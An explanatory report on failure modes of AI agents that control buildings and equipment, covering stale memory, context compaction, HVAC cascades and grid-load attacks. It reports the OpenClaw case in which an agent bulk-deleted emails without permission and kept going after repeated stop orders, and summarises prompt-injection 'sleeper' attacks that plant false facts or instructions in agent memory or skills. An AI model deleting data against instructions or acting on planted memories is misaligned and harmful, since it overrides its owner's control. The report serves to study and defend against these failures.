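| Risky to repeat | Safer to repeat |
|---|---|
| Raise the temperature by 2 °C | Set the temperature to 21 °C |
| Switch the lock to its other position | Lock the door |
| Run the pump for another ten minutes | Run the pump until 14:10 |

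Some actions, such as dispensing a dose of chlorine into a pool, have no safe version of this kind. The agent's software can instead give each command a unique number, so that the device ignores a number it has already processed. But the number does not help if a technician has just added the chlorine by hand, so it is safer to measure the chlorine level as well. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in their database tests, where a check that looked only for the agent's own marker missed work that someone else had already done.

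Even a command like "set to 21 °C" can cause trouble if a copy arrives late. If someone has since turned the heating down to 17 °C, the late copy turns it back up. An expiry time on each command prevents this.

### Facts that changed without anyone saying so

Agents also keep notes that they may use for months, such as which room is the nursery or how long the hall takes to warm up. No fixed age limit suits these notes, because a fact can stay true for years and then change in a day. The agent may also learn of the change only indirectly.

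*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 everyday scenarios. In each, a later remark only implies that an earlier one is outdated, and both appear in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens.

Half of the scenarios involve a change to a single fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another. For example, someone who cycles to work breaks a leg. A heating agent could face the same problem if it had recorded that the hall takes two hours to warm up and the owner later mentioned that a builder had replaced the radiators. The recorded time might now be wrong, although nobody had mentioned the warm-up time.

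The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, they were:

- A direct question: does the user still cycle to work?
- A question with a false premise: since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bike need?
- An ordinary request: can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers for changes to a single fact, then for knock-on changes.

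| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

A model can notice that a memory is outdated and still fail to act on the new fact. When a single fact had changed, Qwen3.5-27B recognised the old information as outdated in 76 per cent of direct questions but used the new information in only 39 per cent of ordinary requests.

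The false-premise scores may matter most for household devices, because owners seldom ask an agent whether its notes are still correct. A request such as "warm the back bedroom for the baby" assumes that the baby still sleeps there, and even the best ordinary model usually accepted such assumptions.

Adding a memory system did not reliably help. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, found the new information for 77.5 per cent of the false-premise questions, but 99 per cent of the answers to those questions were still wrong. Part of the problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored the new information. It retrieved the matching old entry in 60.5 per cent of cases but marked only 3.3 per cent of those entries for an update, leaving the rest in memory alongside the new information.

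As soon as new information arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, decides which old entries to keep, replace or block. It also searches for related facts that the change might affect. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 per cent. On ordinary requests, however, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system.

The scenarios involve conversation rather than equipment, and some require a bold inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. A careful agent might reasonably ask first. When a note determines which room to heat or which door to unlock, asking a question is a small inconvenience compared with making a mistake.

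### The OpenClaw inbox and lost instructions

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called context compaction. The summary may keep the task but leave out a rule about how to do it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described such a case on social media. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduced the post and described Yue's screenshots. Yue had asked OpenClaw, the same agent Leymarie connected to a house, to suggest which emails to archive or delete but do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and in Yue's words the agent "lost my original instruction".

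OpenClaw began running commands to delete emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, then repeated the order to stop in capital letters. Willison describes screenshots in which the agent kept issuing commands between these messages. Yue could not stop it from a phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

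The evidence is mainly Yue's own account and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" the emails. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but had not worked out whether she had missed one. Compaction explains how the original instruction disappeared, but not why the agent carried on after the later messages. The software may have held those messages back until the current run finished.

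Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a simulated inbox and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act without permission. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it, and a scripted message then asked the agent to continue. The researchers counted the sessions in which the agent deleted anything without permission:

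- before compaction: 0 of 100
- after compaction: 30 of 100
- after compaction, with the rule repeated in the next message: 13 of 100

Keeping the rule in the summary made deletions much less likely but did not always prevent them. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect across seven models and 1,323 short simulated sessions. No model broke the rule when the full conversation was available. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, models broke it 30 per cent of the time. In a subset of the tests, Chen checked whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0 per cent when it did and 38 per cent when it did not.

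The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of sessions when it used its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it used a DeepSeek model's. Cutting summaries from 300 to 15 words reduced the share that retained the rule from 88 to 23 per cent.

Compaction mostly affected rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, which models often follow anyway because of their training. Many equipment rules are also specific to one site, such as a rule that two particular pumps must never run together, and a model's training is unlikely to cover them.

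Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction barely changed the task scores of models with very large text limits. But in real coding sessions, it dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore finish its task and still break the owner's rules.

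Storing the rules separately largely solved the problem in tests. Chen's software restored the rule after every compaction, which returned violations to 0 per cent and added about 47 tokens. A program by Wang and colleagues extracted the user's rules from the conversation and attached them to the summary. This preserved over 90 per cent of the rules, compared with 17 per cent on average in the ordinary summaries. Chen also found that violations did not increase when the rule was in the developer's standing instructions, which the agent's software did not summarise.

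The OpenClaw case was entirely digital, but an instruction like "don't open the skylight until I confirm" could disappear from a summary in the same way as an instruction about email. An agent that monitors equipment may reach the limit sooner, because every reading adds text. If it read a 2,000-token description of a building every five minutes, the descriptions alone would reach 100,000 tokens in a little over four hours.

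A stop message sent through the same agent could fail too, and a building's owner might be much farther from the controls than Yue was from the computer. The consequences could also be harder to reverse, because people can often recover deleted emails but not water that has drained from a tank. But a thermostat's upper limit or a boiler's cut-out would still work, because neither depends on the agent's summary.

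### Memories planted by an attacker

A prompt injection can cause harm long after the agent reads it if the agent saves the attacker's text. A malicious web page might lead an agent to save 10 °C as the owner's usual bedroom temperature. Weeks later, the owner asks for "the usual temperature" on a winter night, and the agent sets the heating to 10 °C. The owner's request is genuine, and the web page is no longer part of the conversation.

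Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a sleeper attack in *PLANT, PERSIST, TRIGGER*. They built 474 cases and ran each in four versions, making 1,896 tests per model. In one version, the attack had to work during the same request. In the other three, the malicious text stayed in the conversation, the agent's memory notes or its "skills" (written procedures that the agent reuses). The table shows how often attacks through skills and memory succeeded, averaged across seven models.

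| What the attacker planted | Skills | Memory notes |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to carry out later | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| An instruction to get missing details from the user, then act | 39.0% | 31.5% |
| A false fact | 58.8% | 40.7% |

False facts were the most effective attack. They contain no suspicious order when the agent retrieves them, and the owner wants the agent to use saved preferences. Resistance to immediate attacks did not reliably predict resistance to attacks stored in memory notes or skills. With false facts, GPT-5.4 failed only 0.7 per cent of the immediate tests, but 14.0 per cent of those using memory notes and 63.3 per cent of those using skills.

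A planted record that does nothing at first can still cause harm later. With one model, Qwen3.5-Plus, 60.7 per cent of the false facts saved to memory caused the intended harm in the same session. Testing the remaining ones in a new session raised the total to 94.3 per cent. The success rate of memory attacks on this model fell only from 49.3 to 42.7 per cent when the trigger did not come until the 20th interaction.

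Physical harm accounts for 52 of the 474 cases, including unsafe actions involving connected devices and deliveries. Li and colleagues give no separate success rate for these, so the averages above may not apply to them. A language model simulated all the tools in the main test, so the results measure how often agents sent harmful commands, not how often equipment would have carried them out.

The test conditions probably made the attacks easier, because the agents had standing instructions not to ask the user about missing details, and those with memory had to consult it at the start of each request. A product that asked the user to confirm a setting of 10 °C for the night would stop some of these attacks. However, the researchers also reproduced the attack in OpenCode, a working agent system, using real file and database operations in an isolated workspace.

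With Qwen3.5-Plus, warnings and filters helped against false facts in memory but not against planted instructions. Extra safety instructions reduced the success rate of attacks that used false facts from 49.3 to 35.3 per cent, and a second model that reviewed tool results reduced it to 28.7 per cent. The success rate of attacks that used planted instructions rose from 35.2 to 42.0 per cent with the extra safety instructions and to 38.9 per cent with the reviewing model.

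A more promising approach is to save the source and date of every memory and to ask the owner before storing outside information that could affect a device. The source also matters for software that protects rules from compaction, because if it treats an attacker's text as the owner's rule, it will put that text back into the model's input after every summary.

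## How one wrong command spreads through a building

A wrong command to one device can change the conditions in which other devices work, forcing them to adjust or shut down. This is called a physical cascade. An agent that turns off the wrong lamp only darkens a room, but one that opens the wrong damper, a motorised flap that regulates airflow, can affect the boiler and offices on other floors.

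Three kinds of link carry a cascade through a building:

- **Shared air, water or power.** Rooms on one duct receive the same air, and heating coils on one boiler compete for the same hot water.
- **Controllers that react to each other.** Each controller follows its own rule correctly, but its readings include the effects of what other controllers are doing.
- **Protective shutdowns.** A safety device stops a fan to prevent damage, and every room that depends on the fan loses its air.

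*Field Performance of Commercial Building Load Flexibility Using Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2024) describes an office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California where four rooftop units blow air into a shared space under the floor. A single controller sets the speed of all four supply fans based on the average pressure in that space and the number of rooms requesting cooling. False requests from a few rooms could therefore change the airflow across two floors.

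Even widely used control logic can produce false requests. ASHRAE (2024), the American engineering society for heating and cooling, amended the standard control sequences in its Guideline 36 for this reason. A room's controller should normally request more from the central equipment only when its own valve or control loop is above 95 per cent. Under the old logic, it could send requests below that level, for example while the building was warming up.

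### A damper opens at −10 °C

An air handler mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, heats or cools the mixture, and blows it back to the rooms. Suppose one moves 5 cubic metres of air a second. Each cubic metre weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and warming a kilogram of air by one degree takes about 1 kilojoule. The heat needed is therefore

5 × 1.2 × 1 = 6 kW per degree

It is −10 °C outside, and the return air is at 21 °C. If f is the share of outdoor air, the temperature of the mixture is

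f × (−10) + (1 − f) × 21 = 21 − 31f

With 20 per cent outdoor air, the mixture is at 14.8 °C. The air handler heats it to 18 °C, which takes about 19 kW, and supplies it to the rooms. People, lights and computers warm the rooms the rest of the way.

An agent then commands the outdoor-air damper to open fully. This command is normal in mild weather, when cool outdoor air can replace mechanical cooling, according to the *Building Re-Tuning Training Guide* from PNNL, a US national laboratory. The agent might send it on a freezing day because its weather reading is old or an attacker has planted an instruction. The air handler responds the same way in both cases.

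The incoming air is now at −10 °C, so heating it to 18 °C takes 28 × 6 = 168 kW. The heating coil can supply only 60 kW, which warms the air by 10 degrees, to 0 °C. The table shows what happens at other damper positions.

| Outdoor air | Mixture | Heat needed for 18 °C | Air that the 60 kW coil delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.8 °C | 19 kW | 18 °C |
| 42% | 8 °C | 60 kW | 18 °C |
| 87% | −6 °C | 144 kW | 4 °C |
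| 100% | −10 °C | 168 kW | 0 °C |

The heating coil compensates until the damper is about 42 per cent open, so the rooms stay comfortable and the only sign of a mistake is a higher heating load. Beyond that, each additional ten percentage points of opening makes the supply air 3.1 degrees colder. A limit on the damper's position in freezing weather, enforced outside the model, would have blocked the command.

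The calculation uses one air density for all temperatures, although cold air is denser and takes more heat to warm. It assumes that a fully open damper admits only outdoor air, that the two airstreams mix perfectly, and that the coil's output stays at 60 kW, even though colder air would draw somewhat more heat from the water. It also leaves out humidity and the fan's heat. Correcting these simplifications would change the temperatures by a few degrees, but the coil would still be far too small, because the heat needed is 2.8 times its capacity.

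### The fan stops

Air near freezing can freeze the water inside a coil and split the coil. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Buildings.Controls.OBC.ASHRAE.G36.AHUs.MultiZone.VAV.SetPoints*, a software version of Guideline 36, protects against this in three stages.

| Stage | Supply air | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 4.4 °C for 5 minutes | Moves the outdoor damper to its minimum, requests hot water and heats the air to at least 6 °C |
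| 2 | Below 3.3 °C for 5 minutes | Closes the outdoor dampers for an hour and raises an alarm |
| 3 | Below 1 °C for 5 minutes, or below 3.3 °C for 15 | Stops the fans, closes the outdoor damper, requests hot water, opens the cooling valve and starts the chilled-water pumps |

If the agent had opened the damper to 87 per cent, the supply air would have settled at 4 °C and only stage 1 would have acted, returning the damper to its minimum and ending the event. With the damper fully open, the temperature falls past all three thresholds in quick succession, so the five-minute timers run almost together. Stage 1 may still move the damper in time, unless the agent's command has priority over the controller's, in which case the fan stops about five minutes after the air drops below 1 °C.

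Many air handlers also have a freezestat, a safety switch that shuts the unit down at a low temperature. The US National Institutes of Health design note *Heating and Cooling Coil Freeze Protection Design for 100% Outside Air AHUs* (2023) gives a typical setting of 37 °F (2.8 °C), so the switch could stop the fan before the air reached 0 °C. It can also trip when the average temperature is safe. Penn State's guide for its maintenance staff, *Coils (Steam) Freezestat Trips*, describes a very common problem in which poorly mixed air leaves a cold stream that reaches one part of the switch.

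Before the fan stops, the coil takes 60 kW from the boiler instead of 19 kW. Suppose the boiler can supply 150 kW and the other coils need 100 kW. Total demand rises from 119 to 160 kW, so the water gradually cools and every coil on the loop gives less heat. When the fan stops, the coil has almost no moving air to heat, and demand falls by nearly 60 kW. If the boiler cannot reduce its output quickly enough, the water may overheat until the boiler's cut-out shuts it down, leaving the neighbouring zones without heat as well.

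The rooms served by the stopped air handler no longer get warm air or ventilation. If any of these rooms have small heating coils in their ducts, the controllers open the coils' valves fully as the rooms cool. This barely warms the rooms because no air passes over the coils, but the controllers may keep sending requests for hot water. Neighbouring zones can also lose warm air through open doors, so they need more heat.

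The shutdown lasts until somebody resets it. In the Berkeley software, an operator does this from a workstation, but if the freezestat has a physical reset switch, somebody has to go to the unit. If the agent's command is still holding the outdoor damper open, wind can push cold air onto the coils even with the fan off.

Restarting is also risky. *Unstable Transitions in HVAC Operations* (Ryan, 2026), an engineer's account of a commissioning fault, notes that heating and cooling systems often become unstable when they start up, change between occupied and unoccupied modes, or switch a pump or chiller on or off. In an example from the Penn State guide, the air briefly gets too warm as the air handler enters its daytime mode, so the controller closes the heating valve just as the outdoor damper is opening. The freezestat then trips, even though every controller has followed its rule and nobody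 has sent a wrong command.

### When an agent answers each symptom separately

The open damper produces several alerts, and each has an obvious response that fails to help or makes things worse.

| What the agent reads | Response that looks sensible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supply air is at 0 °C | Raise the supply setpoint from 18 to 22 °C | No change now, because the coil is already at full output, but the rooms may overheat later |
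| Rooms are getting cold | Increase the airflow from 5 to 6 m³ a second | The coil warms the air by only 8.3 degrees, so the supply falls to −1.7 °C |
| Air is stale after the fan stops | Open the outdoor damper | Freezing air can reach the coils |
| Chilled-water pumps are running in midwinter | Stop the pumps and close the cooling valve | Water stops moving through the cooling coil and freezes more easily |
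| A freeze alarm is active | Reset it | The fan restarts with the damper still open, and the protection trips again |

ASHRAE's handbook chapter *Design and Application of Controls* would even seem to support the response to the pumps, because it advises against heating and cooling at the same time unless humidity control requires it. Freeze protection is designed to break this rule, and an agent that isn't told this may "correct" the freeze protection.

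Dividing the work among several agents could make such conflicts more likely. In the simulated building system by Jiang and colleagues, each specialist agent is responsible for a limited area. The coordinating agent works out which steps depend on others, so it could in principle trace all the alerts to the damper. However, the benchmark didn't test whether the specialists would work against each other during an equipment fault.

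When equipment responds slowly, an agent may also correct the same error twice. Suppose an operator has closed the damper and restarted the fan, but the rooms have cooled to 18 °C. Normally, supply air at 18 °C keeps them at 21 °C, because people and equipment add about three degrees. To warm the rooms faster, the agent raises the supply setpoint to 20 °C. Ten minutes later their temperature has barely changed because the walls and furniture are absorbing the heat, so the agent raises the setpoint again, to 22 °C.

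At the original setpoint, the rooms would have returned to about 21 °C. With one correction they would settle near 23 °C, and with two, near 25 °C. The agent then receives complaints that the rooms are too warm. Outdoor air is a standard way to cool a building, so the agent may open the damper again. A conventional controller would admit just enough outdoor air to reach its setpoint, but an agent that opens the damper fully when it is −10 °C outside starts the cascade again.

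To avoid this, an agent needs a record of its recent commands and a waiting time based on how quickly the rooms respond. An urgent safety reading should still override the wait.

### Seconds, hours and days

Pressure changes and electric locks both take effect within seconds. If a fan raises the pressure on one side of a 2-square-metre door by 100 pascals, the air pushes on the door with a force of 200 newtons. Someone pulling at the edge farthest from the hinges needs about half that force, roughly the effort of lifting 10 kilograms, plus enough to overcome the door closer. A child or a frail person may be unable to open it.

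Temperature changes over minutes or hours, while damp may take days to cause mould. Food in a failed cold store can spoil overnight. These slower effects leave time to correct the mistake, but they are easier to miss, and some suddenly become serious when the temperature passes a limit.

In October 2023, a single wrong command caused an outage at an Equinix data centre in Singapore, though no language model was involved. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*, a contractor upgrading the system mistakenly sent a signal that closed the valves from the chilled-water tanks. The halls warmed until computers belonging to the banks DBS and Citibank shut down.

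Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023), the text of the government's answer, reports that about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. DBS and Citibank customers had trouble using the banks' digital services for almost 14 hours. Both banks had backup data centres, but a network misconfiguration delayed recovery at DBS and connection problems delayed it at Citibank. Annual recovery exercises had not revealed either fault.

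A failure at Microsoft's data centres in Sydney two months earlier shows how delay can make a repair impossible. A brief drop in mains voltage stopped the chillers, the machines that cool the water. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels*, some restarted automatically but 13 did not, so staff went to the roofs to restart them one by one. By the time they reached the last five, the water was so warm that the chillers' self-protection blocked the restart.

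According to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), the voltage dropped at 08:41, and the decision to shut down the equipment in two data halls came at 11:34. Turning off the computers stopped them from producing heat but also took their services offline, some for up to 46 hours, as Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney* reports. An agent that kept sending the restart command would have had no more success than the staff.

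### Where airflow protects people

A safe state is the condition equipment should go to when control is lost. For an office air handler about to freeze, this is usually "fan off", since people can tolerate a cold, stuffy room for a while. In other buildings, stopping a fan can put people in danger.

In a fire, different fans may need opposite commands. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1003/3*, a handbook for designing military buildings, calls for smoke detectors in the ducts to stop the supply fan, because ordinary ventilation can carry smoke into other rooms. Some buildings also have fans that raise the air pressure in a stairwell to keep smoke out, and these have to run during a fire. An agent that stopped every fan would let smoke into the escape route. If it restarted the ordinary ventilation because the rooms were stuffy, it could spread smoke to them.

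Many laboratories cannot safely reuse air from their rooms. NIH uses only outdoor air in many of its facilities, to protect people from hazardous chemicals and germs that the work releases. The damper position that was a mistake in the office is normal there, and an air handler of the same size would need equipment that can deliver the full 168 kW. Reducing the outdoor air to save the coil would also reduce the airflow that protects the staff.

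Stopping the supply fan has the same drawback, but a frozen coil can burst and flood the building. NIH warns that such floods can close large areas and disrupt research. It therefore aims to keep the freezestat from tripping by using antifreeze in the heating coils and backup circulation pumps, with emergency power for the pumps. An automatic valve may also shut off the chilled water if a sensor detects a leak.

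Hospital isolation rooms depend on pressure differences that are often only a few pascals. A room for a patient with an airborne infection extracts more air than it supplies, so air flows in from the corridor and germs stay inside. A room for a patient with a weakened immune system supplies more air than it extracts, to keep germs out. The same command to increase supply air may therefore protect one patient and expose people outside the other room. Because the pressure differences are so small, a change in the corridor's air handler could also reverse the flow without any command to the room itself.

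Losing the fan also leaves contaminated air in the room for much longer. If the air mixes perfectly and no new germs enter it, the share remaining after t hours is

e^(−nt)

where n is the number of times per hour that clean air replaces the room's volume. With 12 air changes an hour, the ventilation removes 99 per cent of the germs in about 23 minutes. If the fan stops and leakage provides only half an air change an hour, the same reduction takes more than nine hours.

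### Failures during 104 days of automated control

Research on language models gives little evidence about how often the surrounding equipment fails. Twelve of the 15 control studies in the review by Neubauer and colleagues used only simulations. Conventional automated control has a longer record in real buildings.

In an unusually long trial, a program controlled heating and cooling in the Berkeley office with the shared underfloor air for a total of 104 days between 2020 and 2025 (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*). The program contained no language model. It used model predictive control, which combines a mathematical model of the building with forecasts to choose the cheapest or most efficient settings for the next 24 hours.

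The program worked well overall, and in one round of tests it cut energy use by 45 per cent compared with the building's ordinary controls. But some sensors, data links and machines failed during the project, as the table shows. The table's first three rows come from Blum (2022), which covers the preparations for automated control and its first 31 days.

| What went wrong | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
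| Outdoor temperature sensors read up to 4 °C too low at night and 5 °C too high by day | The program would have received false weather readings | Staff installed better sensors before the trial |
| Maintenance restarted part of the building management system, and later a database server failed | The program's settings stopped reaching the equipment | The ordinary controls took over after 10 minutes each time |
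| A compressor alarm repeatedly shut down cooling in one unit, for up to a few hours | The program could order cooling that was unavailable | The team once told the program about the loss, but later left it alone because that unit had little cooling to do |
| Staff closed the outdoor dampers because of wildfire smoke | The program malfunctioned because it still assumed that outdoor air was available | The researchers added a wildfire mode |
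| Three compressors failed before the spring 2025 tests | One unit had no cooling and another had half | The researchers changed the program's limits |

Neither paper gives a failure rate. The first round lasted 58 days, including periods under ordinary control, and the published account describes at least three interruptions to the program's servers or data links. The third was a power shutdown in the building that housed a server. That is roughly one interruption every 19 days, but it is a minimum count from one building. The rate elsewhere could be higher or lower, because this building had several separate data systems and a research team watching it.

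An agent in the same building would have faced the same faults. The wildfire case is an example of stale state because the program's assumption about outdoor air was correct until staff closed the dampers.

The 2026 paper also considers using language-model agents to set up and supervise such systems. It proposes a supervising agent that would pass critical errors to a person, but warns that a subtly wrong setpoint could do damage before the supervisor intervened. The supervisor would also be a language model, so it could make the same mistakes as the agents it was checking.

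### What slows or contains a cascade

A building's thermal mass, the heat stored in its walls, floors and furniture, gives people time to respond. After the heating stops, the indoor temperature is roughly

T(t) = T_out + (T_start − T_out) · e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the heating stopped and τ is the building's time constant. A heavy, well-insulated building has a large τ. Suppose the rooms start at 21 °C and it is −10 °C outside. With a time constant of 50 hours, they are still at about 18.6 °C after four hours. With a time constant of 10 hours, they have fallen to about 10.8 °C. This ignores sunshine and the heat from people and equipment, which would slow the fall.

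The Berkeley program used the building's thermal mass, its capacity to store heat, to compensate for the broken compressors. After the researchers entered the lost cooling capacity, the program blew cold outdoor air through the building all night. This overcooled some zones and so reduced discomfort during the next day's heat. Thermal mass can also hide a mistake, because rooms may feel normal for hours after the heating has failed.

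Local control loops can absorb a disturbance before it spreads. At 42 per cent outdoor air, the air handler's own controller could still hold the supply at 18 °C without the agent's help. Local controllers can also keep running when the program above them fails, as they did in Berkeley. However, they help only while their equipment has spare capacity. When the heating coil reaches its limit, opening its valve further adds no heat, and heavy demand for hot water can leave less for other air handlers.

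Independent zones limit how far a failure can spread. At a Global Switch data centre in Sydney, a contractor accidentally triggered the fire safety system in one of seven rooms housing backup power equipment. iTnews' *'Fire trip' behind Global Switch power issue* reports that some customers lost power from that supply for more than 30 minutes. Computers connected to two supplies kept running, but smaller machines with a single power cord went offline.

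Two zones with separate controls can still affect each other if they share equipment. For example, if one boiler heats two air handlers, a fault in one air handler can leave the other without enough hot water, even if each has its own fans, dampers and agent.

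## How wrong commands spread through plants, power grids and groups of agents

Inside a building, air and hot water carry the effects of a wrong command from room to room. In a factory or waterworks, pressure can carry them much faster. Devices in different towns can affect each other through the power grid, and agents that share no equipment can still pass each other false statements.

### A valve that closes too fast

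Suppose a cooling-water main 1,200 metres long supplies part of a chemical plant, with water flowing through it at 2 metres a second. An agent misreads a maintenance note as a leak report and closes the valve at the far end. The water next to the valve stops, and the water behind squeezes against it and stops in turn. A wave of high pressure travels back up the pipe, which engineers call a pressure surge or water hammer. If the valve closes quickly enough, the rise in pressure is

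Δp = ρ · a · Δv

where ρ is the water's density, a is the speed of the wave and Δv is the change in the water's speed. In a steel pipe, the wave travels at roughly 1,200 metres a second. The rise is therefore 1,000 × 1,200 × 2 = 2.4 million pascals, or 24 bar. A main that normally runs at 6 bar would reach 30 bar, and if its maker rated it for 16 bar, it could burst.

At the supply end, the wave reflects and comes back as a wave of lower pressure. The round trip takes 2L/a, where L is the pipe's length, which here is 2 seconds. A valve that closes within those 2 seconds causes the full surge. If it takes a longer time T and slows the water steadily, the rise is roughly

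Δp ≈ 2 · ρ · L · Δv / T

Closing the valve over 20 seconds gives a surge of 2.4 bar, a tenth as much. The actual surge would be somewhat larger, because many valves cut off most of the flow near the end of their travel.

The same command can thus be harmless or destructive, depending on the actuator. A motor that takes 30 seconds to turn the valve prevents a violent surge whatever command the agent sends, while a compressed-air actuator may close the valve in one second. An agent that takes about two seconds per control step, like the chiller-control framework mentioned earlier, would then be too slow to protect the pipe, because the pressure would peak before the agent could respond to a new reading.

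The loss of flow spreads more slowly. A main 30 centimetres wide carries about 0.14 cubic metres a second at this speed, so a reserve tank of 50 cubic metres could supply that flow for about six minutes. Once the tank is empty, the equipment overheats and its protection shuts it down. The next unit in the process loses its feed, while the tank before the stopped unit keeps filling.

Machines that share a load can also bring each other down. If N pumps each run at a fraction u of their capacity and one trips, each of the others has to run at

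u · N / (N − 1)

to keep the total flow the same. Four pumps at 52.5 per cent of capacity can lose one and continue at 70 per cent. Now suppose an agent switches off the fourth pump to save electricity. The remaining three run at 70 per cent, which is perfectly normal, but if one of them trips, the last two would need to run at 105 per cent. They may then trip as well. Nothing looked wrong when the agent sent its command, because its only immediate effect was to remove spare capacity.

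### FrostyGoop and the heating in Lviv

Separate sites can fail together if one network controls them all. In January 2024, attackers disrupted a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, in sub-zero temperatures. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes the security company Dragos's findings about the malware involved, FrostyGoop. It sends commands over Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol that dates from 1979, and can read and overwrite the registers in which a controller keeps its inputs, outputs and settings.

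The attackers may have entered the company's network through a router in April 2023, nine months before the attack. The company had not adequately separated the router, its management servers and its heating controllers, so the attackers could send Modbus commands straight to the controllers. They installed older firmware on the controllers, which lacked the monitoring functions the company relied on. They also made the controllers report false measurements, so the heating system operated incorrectly and customers lost heat, although the controllers were not destroyed.

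Accounts of the attack's scale differ. According to Graham and colleagues, it affected more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to fix. Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water, and that the company quickly restored both (*FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*). The figure of 600 buildings may include every building the facility supplied.

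The attack shows how far valid commands can reach when nothing separates the controllers from the rest of a network. An agent with a Modbus write tool on that network could have reached the same controllers, and could have cut off the heating without any attacker by writing to the same wrong register on each one. But no language model took part, and the attackers chose their commands after months of access, so the case doesn't show how often an agent would send harmful commands.

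### 100,000 heaters at once

Household devices can affect each other even without a common control network, because they draw on the same grid. If 100,000 homes each switch on a 3 kW heater at the same moment, demand rises by

100,000 × 3 kW = 300,000 kW = 300 MW

The 3 kW figure is realistic. *Electrical Grid Attack via IoT Devices Successfully Simulated* (Loeb, 2018) gives a range of 1.5 to 5 kW for internet-connected heaters and air conditioners.

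Grids normally cope with millions of heaters because people switch them on at different times. If each of these heaters ran 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would draw about 90 MW in total, typically varying by less than half a megawatt. A shared command to switch on removes that averaging. It would add 210 MW if 30 per cent of the heaters were already on, and the full 300 MW only if all of them were off.

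The continental European grid keeps 3,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of several large power stations. The heaters would use a tenth of it, so it would take a million homes to use it all. A small island grid has much less to spare. The frequency of an alternating-current grid falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down. Before any reserve responds, it falls at a rate of about

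f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the extra demand and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H measures how much energy their spinning parts store, in seconds of full output. With f₀ at 50 Hz, H at 4 seconds and S at 3,000 MW, an extra 300 MW lowers the frequency by 0.625 Hz a second. It would drop from 50 to 49 Hz, where many grids begin to disconnect customers automatically, in 1.6 seconds. On a grid a hundred times larger, the same drop would take 160 seconds, and the reserve would act long before then.

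In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated attackers who switch many hijacked household appliances on or off at once. A sudden rise in demand lowers the grid's frequency, which can make generators disconnect to avoid damage, worsening the power shortage. In the simulations, such attacks caused local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, objected that this analysis left out protections that grids already have, such as load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. When the model included these protections, attacks could still cause outages but usually not a general blackout. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) reopened the question by modelling an attacker with information about the state of the grid. Such an attacker can choose where and when extra demand does the most harm,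 so the number of heaters alone is a poor measure of the danger.

Agents could cause the same jump in demand by accident. If many households used one service, a faulty update or a message about cheap electricity at 18:00 could make all its agents turn on the heating at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a related scenario, not tested in an experiment, in which agents that trade electricity copy each other and destabilise the market. Ordinary software can reduce the risk by adding a random delay before each home's heating turns on. If the delays spread the 300 MW over half an hour, demand rises by about 10 MW a minute.

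### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

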